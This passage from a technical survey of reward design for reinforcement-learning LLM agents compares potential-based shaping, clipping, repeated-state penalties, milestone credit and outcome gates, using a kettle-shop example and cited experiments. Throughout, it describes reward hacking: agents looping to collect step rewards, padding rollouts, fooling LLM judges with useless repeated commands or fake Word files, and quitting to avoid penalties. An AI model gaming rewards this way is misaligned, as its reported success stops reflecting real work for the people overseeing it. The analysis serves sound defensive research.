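The agent cannot change the first state, so if the last state always has a potential of zero, the bonuses shift the return of every rollout from a given starting point by the same amount. The ranking of the rollouts and the best policy therefore stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As stated in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), any bonus that does not have this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

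Using a PRM's scores as potentials is attractive when the PRM is unreliable, because its errors cannot make a bad policy optimal. Parr notes that a badly chosen potential can still slow learning and lead the agent to explore in the wrong places. The ideal potential is the expected return from each state under the best policy. A PRM that predicts the chance of eventual success is an attempt to estimate something close to that.

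The bonus in potential-based shaping has the opposite sign to Delta's, and this affects which action gets the credit. The return from a step under potential-based shaping contains −Φ(current state), which is the same for every action available in that state. Under Delta, the return contains the step's own score, so the agent can still raise its return by choosing a step that the PRM scores highly. Delta limits how much the agent can gain from the PRM's errors, while potential-based shaping removes that gain when its conditions hold.

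### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee can easily fail at the end of a rollout. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ close to 1, the agent prefers the second state because it keeps the potential. Grześ proposes counting the potential as zero wherever a rollout stops, even at a step limit. In the kettle shop, an agent that runs out of steps on the cart page would otherwise keep 0.9 without buying anything.

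The proof assumes that each state has one potential, but a PRM for agents usually reads the whole rollout so far. As Yang and colleagues explain, the state of a language model is normally its entire sequence of tokens, which only gets longer. An agent that returns to the results page is therefore in a new state, and the PRM may score the page 0.5 on the first visit and 0.6 on the second. The loop then adds 0.1 to the agent's reward. The terms in the middle still cancel, and the agent loses the 0.1 at the end, provided the trainer scores each point in the rollout once and uses that number as both the "next" and the "current" potential. If the trainer queries the PRM twice and gets different scores, the terms no longer cancel. The proof is also harder to apply when the agent works from a summary of its history and the PRM reads the full record, because the score then depends on information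 missing from the agent's state.

Normalising step rewards within a group is the third way to lose the guarantee. Suppose the two steps of a lap in the shop receive +0.2 and −0.2, and the trainer then subtracts the group's average step reward from every step. If the average is −0.05, each lap totals +0.1. If it is +0.05, each lap totals −0.1, and any two useful steps also lose 0.1. PURE's single-step responses came from the same kind of error, a subtraction repeated for each step.

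Gao and colleagues normalised ordinary summed scores using a method from DeepSeek's earlier DeepSeekMath project. Greedy accuracy fell from 29.66% after the second epoch to 12.36% by the fifth. Normalising probably delayed the collapse because an average step then added nothing to the total, but the model could still raise its total by repeating steps that scored above average.

Normalising whole-rollout totals, as GRPO usually does, is safe but makes the bonus useless. All four rollouts in a group start from the same page, so potential-based bonuses change their totals by the same constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. If all four rollouts fail, their advantages are still zero. The algorithm can learn from the bonuses only if it assigns credit separately to steps or short stretches of a rollout.

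A proof about complete returns does not cover everything PPO responds to, because PPO learns from single rewards and short sums of them, which it also rescales. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines this problem in simulated navigation with a discount factor of 0.99. In one version, the shaping potential was negative and rose toward zero at the goal. An agent that stood still or bumped into a wall then earned a small bonus at every step, and the bonus was larger further from the goal. This bonus did not change which policy was best, but it could still affect what PPO learned. Adding a constant to make the potential positive gave standing still a small penalty instead, but it also caused a large deduction on the step that reached the goal, which weakened the signal for finishing.

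The kettle shop has the same drawback. With potentials of 0 at the start, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 along the way and 0 at the end, the steps of a direct purchase earn 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The purchase earns the least because the drop in potential from 0.9 to 0 cancels most of its reward of 1. An algorithm that looks only one step ahead would have little incentive to buy.

These problems affect the speed and direction of learning, but they are milder than those that arise without potentials. In the same navigation task, an agent with a naive progress bonus could step back and forth between two neighbouring cells and collect a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as it would get for reaching the goal.

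### The kettle under each rule

The table applies the rules to the three routes from the kettle example. A confirmed purchase adds 1 in every row, there is no discount, and the potential is 0 at the start and wherever a rollout stops.

| Rule | Direct purchase (4 steps) | Ten laps, no purchase (20 steps) | Nine laps, then purchase (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.1 | 12 | 12.7 |
| Clip, threshold 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
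| Delta | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Change in potential | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With Clip, each visit to the results page subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, and visits to other pages add nothing. Delta keeps only the first page's score, and the minimum keeps only the lowest score. Under every rule except the sum, buying directly gives a higher reward than looping without buying, and nine extra laps do not increase the reward for a purchase.

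Only Clip penalizes the agent for looping before it buys, though. Under the other three bounded rules, a direct purchase and a roundabout one score the same, so the agent has no reason to avoid looping. Discounting would favor the direct purchase. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a purchase is worth 0.97 on the fourth step and 0.83 on the twentieth. An explicit penalty for repeated pages would also favor the direct purchase.

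Taken literally, Delta encourages an agent to put off the final step, although its totals do not show this. If an agent on the cart page buys now, the return from that step is 1, because the last step gets no process reward. If it first goes back to the product page and buys later, the return from going back is 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. The detour lowers the previous step's reward by 0.7, but PPO does not count that reduction against the decision to go back. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because the product page then scores 0 and both choices return 1. This may partly explain why the combination gave Gao and colleagues their best greedy result, though they did not test that explanation.

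Without the outcome reward of 1 for a purchase, none of the bounded rules gives the agent an incentive to buy the kettle. All three routes then earn 0.5 under either Delta or the minimum, and 0 under the change in potential. Under Clip they earn −0.1, −1.0 and −0.9, so the agent would do best to stop before its first click, much as PURE's policy learned to reply with nothing.

The outcome reward also has to be large enough to outweigh the step penalties. If a difficult purchase takes thirty steps that each score 0.1 below Clip's threshold, the agent loses 3 in penalties and gains only 1 for succeeding, so it would get more reward by giving up, even if it were certain to succeed.

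## How can training stop paying for repeated states and repeated milestones?

Delta, potential-based shaping and the worst-step rule all stop a loop from adding reward, but an agent that goes in circles before buying the kettle still scores as well as one that buys it directly. A trainer can address the looping itself by recording what the agent has already seen or achieved in the current rollout.

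### Two records

A *repeated-state penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from a step's reward when the step produces a state that already occurred in the rollout. To detect repeats, the training code keeps a record of earlier states and compares the new state with all of them after each action. It adds the new state to the record if it finds no match.

*One-time credit* uses a list of milestones, such as reaching the cart. The trainer rewards the agent the first time it reaches a milestone, then crosses that milestone off the list, so reaching it again brings no reward.

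| Rule | Direct purchase | Ten laps, no purchase | Nine laps, then purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of PRM scores | 3.1 | 12 | 12.7 |
| Sum, minus 0.1 per repeated page | 3.1 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Sum, minus 1 per repeated page | 3.1 | −6 | −3.3 |
| One-time credit | 3.1 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| One-time credit, minus 0.1 per repeated page | 3.1 | −0.6 | 1.5 |

A penalty used alone must be at least 0.6 per page to stop the loop from adding reward, because each lap earns 1.2 for two repeated pages. With one-time credit, a small penalty is enough to make the direct purchase the best route.

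The penalty also misses an agent that follows "related products" links from one kettle to the next, because it never returns to a page. In twenty steps, the agent visits one results page and 19 product pages and earns 13.8, more than looping earned. One-time credit limits the total to 1.2, provided that all product pages count as the same milestone.

One-time credit would also suit checklist scores like Web-Shepherd's, which otherwise keep rewarding the agent for items it finished long ago. The trainer would reward each item only when the PRM first marks it "Yes". But longer rollouts give the PRM more chances to be wrong. If it has an independent 5% chance at each step of wrongly marking an unfinished item "Yes", the chance of at least one false reward in twenty steps is 64%.

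### Undoing a milestone

In the shop, the agent can empty its cart and fill it again. If the trainer puts the milestone back on the list whenever the cart is empty, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 for every refill. If the milestone stays crossed off, the agent is not penalized for emptying the cart, and if it does so by mistake, it gets no credit for putting the kettle back.

The alternative is to subtract reward when the agent loses progress. *SWE-MILE* (2026) does this for software agents, using potential-based shaping. Its progress score reflects which relevant files the agent has opened and which tests its code passes, and the reward for each step is the change in that score. Rereading a file doesn't change the score, so it earns no reward. An agent that breaks a feature and then repairs it loses reward for the break before it gains any for the repair.

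*SWE-MILE* also clips the reward for large changes in test results and treats gains and losses differently. Clipping needs care because it can again let an agent gain reward by breaking and repairing the same tests. Suppose a trainer caps both gains and losses at 0.3 per step. An agent that breaks five tests worth 0.2 each in a single edit loses 0.3 instead of 1. It then repairs them one at a time and gains 0.2 for each, for a net gain of 0.7. Capping only the gains would avoid this.

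Someone also has to write the list of milestones. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) updates the milestones as a phone-operating agent's strategy changes, and reports gains with GRPO and two other algorithms.

### A controlled test of the penalty

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a repeated-state penalty. It used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling a mug and putting it away. The method compared the text that the agent read after each action with all the earlier text in the rollout, and subtracted 1/40 of the success reward for an exact match. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every impossible action, so the agent is penalized for each impossible action after the first, even if it tries a different one.

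The researchers trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same settings, random seed and training games, but applied the penalty to only one. They then tested both on 128 tasks in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones.

| After 100 training steps | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, familiar scenes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Tasks completed, new scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
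| Steps that returned text already seen (familiar scenes) | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Tasks in which the agent found the target object (familiar scenes) | 76.6% | 87.5% |

The penalized agent's exploration improved before its success rate did. Around training step 50, both agents completed about 21% of their training tasks, but the penalized agent saw 21.6 different observations per rollout, compared with 14.7 for the other. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty helped the agent search, although each setting had only one training run. The penalized agent reached 94.0% after 300 training steps, but the researchers compared that figure with other methods, not with an unpenalized run of the same length. Some of the benefit may therefore be faster learning.

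This experiment had no PRM. Because the agents looped without any step reward, a penalty of 1/40 could make a difference. A PRM reward of 0.7 for returning to a product page would far outweigh that penalty.

### When do two states match?

Exact matching works in ALFWorld because the simulator builds its text from templates. Dupty and colleagues point out that it can miss near-duplicates but never penalizes new text. On a live shopping site, it would miss nearly every repeat, since a new advertisement or stock count makes each reload look like a new page. It can also flag new states as repeats. Many terminal commands print nothing when they succeed, so two different file edits return the same empty text.

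*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by counting a step as a loop only if the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same output. Edits to two different files therefore no longer count as a loop.

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats two web pages as the same state only if their addresses match after standardization, which keeps only the essential parameters. A form usually has the same address before and after the agent fills it in, so the pages must also have either identical screenshot hashes or consistent sequences of effective actions since the address changed.

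*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other evidence that the state has changed, including page structure, form contents and database changes. In a simulated shop, the database is probably the best evidence because it records what is in the cart regardless of how the page looks. The trainer can't read the database on someone else's live site. For a coding agent, files and test results can show whether the state has changed.

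None of these methods reliably catches a loop that the agent rewords. It can search for "electric kettle", then "kettle electric", then "kettle, electric", and get a slightly different address and page each time. Dupty and colleagues argue that their agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, because it chooses its actions but not the text it receives. A web agent has more influence over that text, since its query appears on the page. Where text varies freely, Dupty and colleagues suggest measuring similarity with embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). This requires a similarity threshold, and an agent could learn to vary its repeated states just enough to stay below it.

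The agent also has to be able to recognize a repeat. Long-running agents often replace their older history with a summary. Chen, Singh and colleagues found that this raised the share of tasks containing a loop from 29.0% to 57.3% for the Qwen3-8B model. When they deleted the record of the latest tool call, the model repeated the call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. A penalty based on the full history would punish this agent for repeats it could not recognize.

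### TGPO's tree and its cycle penalty

TGPO trains on recorded attempts. It merges matching states from several attempts at a task into a tree, which shows what followed each action that the agent tried on a given page. Each step then gets a reward with four parts:

step reward = accuracy + format + redundancy + α × subgoal

Accuracy is 1 if a vision-language model confirms that the action changed the page as expected, and format is 1 if the action is valid. Redundancy is −1 if the step completes a cycle in the tree and 0 otherwise. The weight α is between 2 and 5, and the last term measures progress:

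subgoal = length of the shortest route / (steps taken so far + fewest steps still needed)

Suppose the agent is on the kettle's product page after two steps. Adding the kettle to the cart gives a subgoal term of 4 / (3 + 1) = 1, and going back to the results gives 4 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. With α = 2, the cart step earns 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4, and the backward step earns 1 + 1 − 1 + 1.33 = 2.33. The backward step's reward is positive despite the penalty, and it would still be above 1 after a hundred laps. If a trainer added these rewards up, the agent could increase its total by looping. TGPO instead compares the actions available in the same state and trains the policy to prefer the one with the higher reward, so only the differences between the rewards matter.

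On 300 tasks from real websites, TGPO raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B from 26.8% to 38.4% and cut redundant steps from 3.31 to 2.52 per task. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse actions, reached 34.0% and 2.88 redundant steps with labels from the same tree. On 50 Chinese shopping tasks, TGPO raised a larger model's success rate from 36.7% to 78.6% and cut redundant steps from 4.95 to 0.97, but supervised fine-tuning alone had already reached 70.3% and 1.26. The ablations test the tree and the reward-based weighting of the pairs, but none removes the cycle penalty, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

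### Step rewards that can only subtract

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents for software and terminal work with three kinds of reward, including an outcome reward and a stage reward, each either 1 or −1. The stage reward records whether the agent met the goal of each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug. A language model makes some of the stage judgments, and an agent can fool it with steps that achieve nothing. For instance, if the judge checks for repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, the agent can just run the same test several times.

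The third reward targets these rituals. Each step gets −1 if it breaks any of six rules and 0 if it doesn't. The rules prohibit:

- running the same command for the third time in a row
- running commands that do nothing, such as a bare "sleep"
- printing fixed text
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking no action before the final step
- rerunning a command within a stage when no tool call has changed the environment

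Python code parses the commands, and Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, represents and checks their properties. No language model decides whether the agent broke a rule. The researchers deliberately left out positive scores so that the policy could not collect enough of them to outweigh the other rewards.

Breaking a rule sets the step's reward to −1, unless it is already lower:

| Result | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
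|---|---|---|
| Task solved, stage passed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Task solved, stage failed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Task failed, stage passed | −0.8 | −1 |
| Task failed, stage failed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty is severe in a successful rollout and slight or absent in a failed one. When some but fewer than 75% of a group's attempts succeed, the group receives only the outcome reward, without the penalty.

They then repeated a 30-step training run without the six rules. Success on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, was 49.4%, compared with 56.0% with the rules. The agent trained without the rules issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model, while the researchers saw almost none with the rules. This result is more relevant to exploited step rewards than the ALFWorld result, because here a learned judge was rewarding the repetition. However, the count includes only repetition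 that the rules can detect, and an agent might evade them by making a trivial change to its test command each time.

The argument for penalty-only rewards is that rewarding a useless step by mistake teaches the agent to repeat it, while failing to penalize the step adds no reward for it. Another reward may still encourage the step, however. The more serious error for a penalty is to punish useful actions, which discourages the agent from taking them.

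Normalization can undo part of this protection. Suppose four of ten steps get −1 and the other six get 0. Subtracting the mean of −0.4 gives each of those six steps +0.4, including any pointless ones that the rules did not penalize.

The agent model in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, avoids this because the step adjustment comes after the comparison with the group. Training multiplies the rollout's advantage by a weight between −1 and 1 for each step:

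step advantage = weight × rollout advantage, if the rollout advantage is positive

A weight of 0 removes the credit for a repeated or failed tool call, and a negative weight reverses it. In a group of four rollouts with one success, a repeated call in the successful rollout might get 0 or −1.5, where an ordinary step gets +1.5. Every step in the three failed rollouts keeps its −0.5. The weights must apply only to successful rollouts, because a weight of −1 would turn the −0.5 for a repeated call in a failed rollout into positive credit. No step can receive more credit than its rollout's outcome provides, so the agent gains no reward by adding steps. The published reward curves cover the whole training recipe and do not isolate the effect of the weights.

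### Repetition that helps

An agent should rerun a test after fixing a bug, and Wang and colleagues allow this because the edit changes the environment between the two runs. But an agent waiting for a slow build breaks their rules if it checks the status twice with no change in between, or if it waits with a bare "sleep". *DeLoop*'s definition permits a repeated call that returns something new, but a status check may return "still running" many times before the build finishes. A tool that waits until the job has finished would remove the need to check repeatedly.

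Backing out of a dead end is also hard to distinguish from looping. Suppose the first kettle is out of stock but another is available. The agent should return to the results. If a single return counts as a cycle, that step gets a reward of 2.33 under TGPO's formula with α at 2. Opening the sold-out kettle's reviews instead leads to a new page that is five steps from a purchase. That step has a subgoal term of 4 / (3 + 5) = 0.5 and gets a reward of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so training would favor opening the useless page. Returning to the results gets the higher reward only if α is above 6, which is outside the range the researchers used.

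One remedy is to penalize repeats only after the first few. *PokeRL* (2026), which describes an agent for the video game Pokémon Red, applies a small penalty after three visits to the same position and a larger one after five. It also gives the agent a small bonus for breaking out of a repetitive pattern. An agent might start loops just to earn that bonus, unless the penalty for being in a loop is at least as large.

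Another remedy is to penalize repetition only when separate evidence shows that it is wrong. In *VAGEN* (2025), agents that work from images learned to reuse sentences that had earned high rewards, even when they no longer fit the situation. The training code subtracts 0.1 only if a response is repetitive and doesn't match the true state well enough. This check needs the true state, which a simulator can provide but a live website usually can't.

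### Giving up to avoid the penalty

Like Clip's step penalties, repeat penalties can make quitting the better choice. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of making a purchase that earns a reward of 1, and expects to revisit ten pages at a penalty of 0.025 each. It would lose 0.05 on average by continuing. The ALFWorld experiment could not reveal this problem because its agents had no command for giving up, and their failed attempts ran until the step limit.

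*DeLoop* provides a better test. Its main tasks come from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into sequences of tool calls, and the agent can end a task at any time by submitting an answer. The paper trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with a penalty for each looping step. Separately, it trained Qwen3-8B using DPO on pairs of actions from the model's own rollouts. In each pair, the worse choice was a looping action and the better choice was the first later action that broke the loop. The paper also placed each model at 250 points where a loop had occurred and recorded what the model did next.

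| | Before training | Loop penalty | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks containing a loop | 57.3% | 15.0% | 6.1% |
| Tasks solved | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.9% |
| At a loop point: repeats the looping action | 15.6% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| At a loop point: takes the recorded way out | 20.8% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| At a loop point: submits an answer | 3.6% | 26.0% | 24.0% |

Both methods removed most of the loops without making the agent any more likely to take the recorded way out of them. Instead, the agent became about seven times as likely to submit an answer and stop. Sometimes that is correct, because it has all the information it needs. But the share of solved tasks hardly changed, so much of the reduction probably came from ending hopeless attempts sooner, which saves computing power. DPO on the same kind of pairs did help larger models, raising success by about 7 percentage points at both 14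 and 32 billion parameters, although those runs did not use the penalty.

A discount on success discourages retries without punishing an agent for failing. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, let a search agent submit several answers to a question and told it after each one how well it matched the correct answer. The reward for correctness is:

reward = answer score × α^(number of submissions)

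Here α is at most 1. If α were 0.9, an agent would earn 0.36 by stopping after a first answer that scored 0.4, but 0.81 by giving a perfect second answer. Another attempt is worthwhile if it has a reasonable chance of success. Wrong answers cannot push this reward below zero, so the agent has no reason to quit early on a difficult question, except to avoid a separate penalty on very long outputs.

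## Does paying step rewards only when the task is verified as done stop exploitation?

Counting step rewards only when the task is verified as done stops one kind of exploitation. An agent asked to buy a kettle, for example, gains nothing by looping until it runs out of steps, because its step rewards don't count unless it buys the kettle. It can still loop first and buy the kettle afterwards, though. The method also depends on how accurately the verifier detects a finished task.

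### Ways to tie step rewards to the outcome

In the table, E is the verifier's decision, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and P is the sum of a rollout's step rewards.

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Small weight | total reward = E + w × P, with w well below 1 |
| Hard gate | total reward = E × (1 + P), with E either 0 or 1 |
| Soft gate | total reward = E + g(E) × P, where g rises from 0 as E rises |
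| Agreement filter | a step's advantage counts only if it has the same sign as the rollout's outcome advantage |
| Outcome-conditional PRM | step reward = log(probability that this step keeps the attempt on course, given that the earlier steps did) |

Giving step rewards a small weight, w, is the simplest option, but in the kettle shop w has to be very small. A direct purchase earns 1 + 2.1w and ten laps without a purchase earn 12w, so with a limit of twenty steps, the purchase earns more only if w is below about 0.10. With a limit of a hundred steps, the agent can complete fifty laps, so w has to be below 0.017. At that weight, step rewards add less than 0.04 to the reward for a direct purchase.

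Under GRPO, a small weight w also gives no protection when every attempt in a group fails, because E is then 0 for all of them and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels w. If three failed attempts stop at the cart and a fourth loops ten times, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.5 whether w is 1 or 0.001.

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, treat this cancellation as a benefit, because groups with identical outcomes can still teach the policy something. Their method has no gate. It adds the two rewards:

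total reward = w × outcome reward + (1 − w) × process reward

For the first 50 updates, w is 1, so the reward depends only on the outcome. After that, the training code draws a new w between 0 and 1 at random for each group. When w is below 0.5, a wrong answer that passes every process check gets a higher reward than a right answer that passes none.

Two features limit the damage from exploiting this. The process reward for a whole rollout cannot exceed 1, so extra steps cannot raise it indefinitely. The reward also comes from fixed rules rather than a learned PRM, which check, for instance, whether a quoted passage appears in the source or whether an arithmetic equality holds.

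On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.73% after training on outcome rewards alone, 60.18% with the rule-based process rewards added, and 58.28% with process rewards from a language-model judge instead. Xu and colleagues also trained the model on process rewards alone, this time computed by checking the agent's evidence against human annotations. It scored 47.27%, barely above the untrained model's 46.78%, so even accurate process rewards were a poor substitute for outcome rewards. Despite the paper's title, its agents worked over short horizons, which leaves little room for padding.

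### The kettle behind a gate

| Rule | Direct purchase (4 steps) | Ten laps, no purchase (20 steps) | Ten laps, then purchase (22 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.1 | 12 | 13.9 |
| Small weight, w = 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 2.29 |
| Hard gate | 3.1 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Hard gate with one-time credit | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |

The hard gate removes all the reward for looping if the agent never buys, but none of it if the agent loops and then buys. Its effect therefore changes as the agent improves. Early in training, a group might contain one direct purchase and three endless loops. The gate would then raise the purchase's advantage from −1.5 to +1.5.

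Later in training, all four attempts may end in a purchase, one of them after ten laps. The rewards are then 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 and 13.9, and the padded attempt gets the +1.5 advantage. The gate therefore works best while the agent is bad at the task and stops helping once the agent is good at it, a gap that one-time credit closes.

An agreement filter has the same weakness. If a padded purchase is the only success in its group, its outcome advantage is positive, so the filter keeps the credit for every lap that the PRM scores above average.

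### Gates in practice

*Posterior-GRPO* (2025) trains models to write code. A learned model scores the quality of their reasoning, and that score counts only if the finished program passes its tests. The paper reports results 4.5% better than those from training on test outcomes alone.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), mentioned earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*, gives a fuller account of what happens without a gate. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent on a weighted sum of five terms. One was F1, which here measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Another rewarded "grounding", meaning that the words of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three penalised the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Formulas computed all five terms, so this was not a PRM,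 but as with an ungated PRM, the agent could earn behavioural rewards without being right.

At training step 500, the agent's average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the agent produced a run of overlong outputs that were truncated. Verma suspected the length limit was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

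The repair was a soft gate:

gate = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

reward = F1 + gate × (grounding reward − penalties)

The gate is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma writes that the hacking stopped. The later ablations support a milder claim, since a run without the gate is listed as surviving but performing worse. Training on F1 alone collapsed, with the agent spamming searches, so the behavioural terms seem to have been useful once something limited them.

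The resulting agent averaged 28.2% across six benchmarks, below the 33.9% averaged by Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter agent trained on outcome rewards. However, Search-R1 was trained with about eight times as many examples per update.

The main advantage of a smooth gate is that a nearly correct answer gets more reward than a badly wrong one, which gives the policy a signal to learn from. Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is a weak reason because policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO never differentiate the reward.

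This advantage has a drawback when the step rewards have no upper limit. Suppose the kettle verifier gives 0.5 for a kettle in the wrong colour. Under Verma's formula, ten laps followed by buying the wrong kettle earns 0.5 + 0.31 × 12.9 = 4.5, while buying the right one directly earns 1 + 0.73 × 2.1 = 2.5.

The formula also gates the penalties. When F1 is 0, neither the penalties nor the grounding reward applies, so a failing agent can search any number of times without being penalized. A trainer could apply the penalties regardless of F1, but that brings back the incentive to give up early on hard tasks.

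Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, used a gate for a narrower purpose. Their agents do office work that ends in a file, such as a spreadsheet or a report, and a language model scores the result against a rubric. Some agents wrote plain text into a file and gave it the extension of a Word document. The judge read the text and awarded partial credit for a file that was not a valid Word document. The researchers put a deterministic check in front of the judge:

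reward = (1 if the required files exist and are valid, otherwise 0) × rubric score

The same 4-billion-parameter-class model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, was trained with and without a check that gave step rewards only when the task was verified as done. The training reward rose steadily with the check, but without it the reward collapsed after training step 40 and the policy's choices became much more random.

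This is evidence that the check stabilised training, but less clearly evidence about reward hacking, which normally shows up as a reward that keeps rising. The gate also multiplies a final score rather than step rewards, and it tests only a precondition of success. A valid spreadsheet full of wrong figures passes the gate, so the judge still has to catch the errors.

### When every attempt fails

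A hard gate gives no signal if every attempt in the group fails. If an agent succeeds with probability p, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G, which is 66% for a 5% success rate and eight attempts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that all attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on 45.6% of problems in the MATH training set and on 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of ordinary GRPO training reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

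Verma recommends dealing with this before introducing a gate, either by first training the model on worked examples, by giving partial credit, or by starting with easier tasks. VeriGate's answer is to turn the gate around and use the PRM only where the verifier has nothing to say:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a problem, and the verifier checks each final answer.
2. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO on the outcomes and ignores the PRM.
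3. If all are right, the PRM also stays off.
4. If all are wrong, the training code adds up the PRM scores from each step to the end of its answer. It subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage for that step.

The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six mathematics benchmarks.

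| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Outcomes only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected variant) | 26.6% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem, no gate | 21.7% |
| Product of the PRM scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of the PRM scores, used only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |

The paper describes VeriGate's gain over GRPO as about 20%. That figure averages the relative gains on each benchmark, but the absolute gain is 3.0 percentage points. Most of it comes from one benchmark, AMC. Without AMC, the gain is 1.1 points, and Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, scores a point higher than VeriGate. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

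The gate, which restricts the PRM to groups without a success, made a much larger difference. It raised the average by 6 points with VeriGate's step advantages and by nearly 17 with the product of scores. This is strong evidence against using a PRM on problems where the verifier already separates good attempts from bad, but rather weak evidence that the PRM helps much on the others.

Agrawal and colleagues also had a second PRM score the same answers, to check whether each policy had learned the quirks of the PRM it was trained against. The policy trained on the product of scores got 0.51 from its own PRM and 0.03 from the second one. VeriGate's policy got 0.20 and 0.14. VeriGate's answers therefore scored higher on the independent PRM, but they were not correct more often, as fewer than 2% of either policy's answers in this comparison were correct.

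Because step 4 adds up scores, it would bring the kettle loop back for an agent. In a group where three failed attempts stop at the cart and the fourth loops ten times, the first step of the loop has a sum of 12 and gets an advantage of about +2. The step that reaches the cart has a sum of 0.9 and gets about −1. The policy would learn to loop on the tasks it cannot yet do.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or scaling all the sums in a group equally leaves the advantages unchanged. But a habit that raises every step's score by 0.1 shifts the sums unequally, adding 2 to the first sum of a twenty-step rollout and only 0.3 to that of a three-step one. Their experiments covered only mathematics and limited the smaller model to 512 tokens per answer, so the policy had little room to pad its answers. A web agent would need one of the bounded rules, or one-time credit, inside the fallback.

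### Training the PRM to predict the outcome

The methods so far take the PRM's scores as given and decide when to count them. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the connection to the outcome into the PRM, an approach they call conditional reward modelling (CRM). The model estimates h, the probability that a step is the one where the attempt goes irretrievably wrong, given that it was still on course before. The chance that the whole attempt is correct is then a product over its steps:

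probability of success = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

The reward for step t is log(1 − h_t), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the predicted probability of success. If three steps have h values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the predicted probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.68. The rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, which sum to −0.38, the logarithm of 0.68. No reward can be above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total.

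Training uses labelled attempts. For a correct attempt, the loss pushes the predicted probability of success up. For an incorrect one, it pushes that probability down and also pushes the model to place the error at the labelled step. Training with these error locations improved accuracy in a test where the model picked the best of many answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 answers to choose from to 38.2% with 128, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the model overrates. With all the error locations included, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

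Zhang and colleagues then used several reward models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward model | Without verified answers | With verified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE (worst-step credit) | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the answers filled with repeated text. The CRM run did not collapse in this way. It did nearly as well without verified answers as with them, although some of the benchmarks are tiny. On AIME 2024, adding verified answers lowered the score from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

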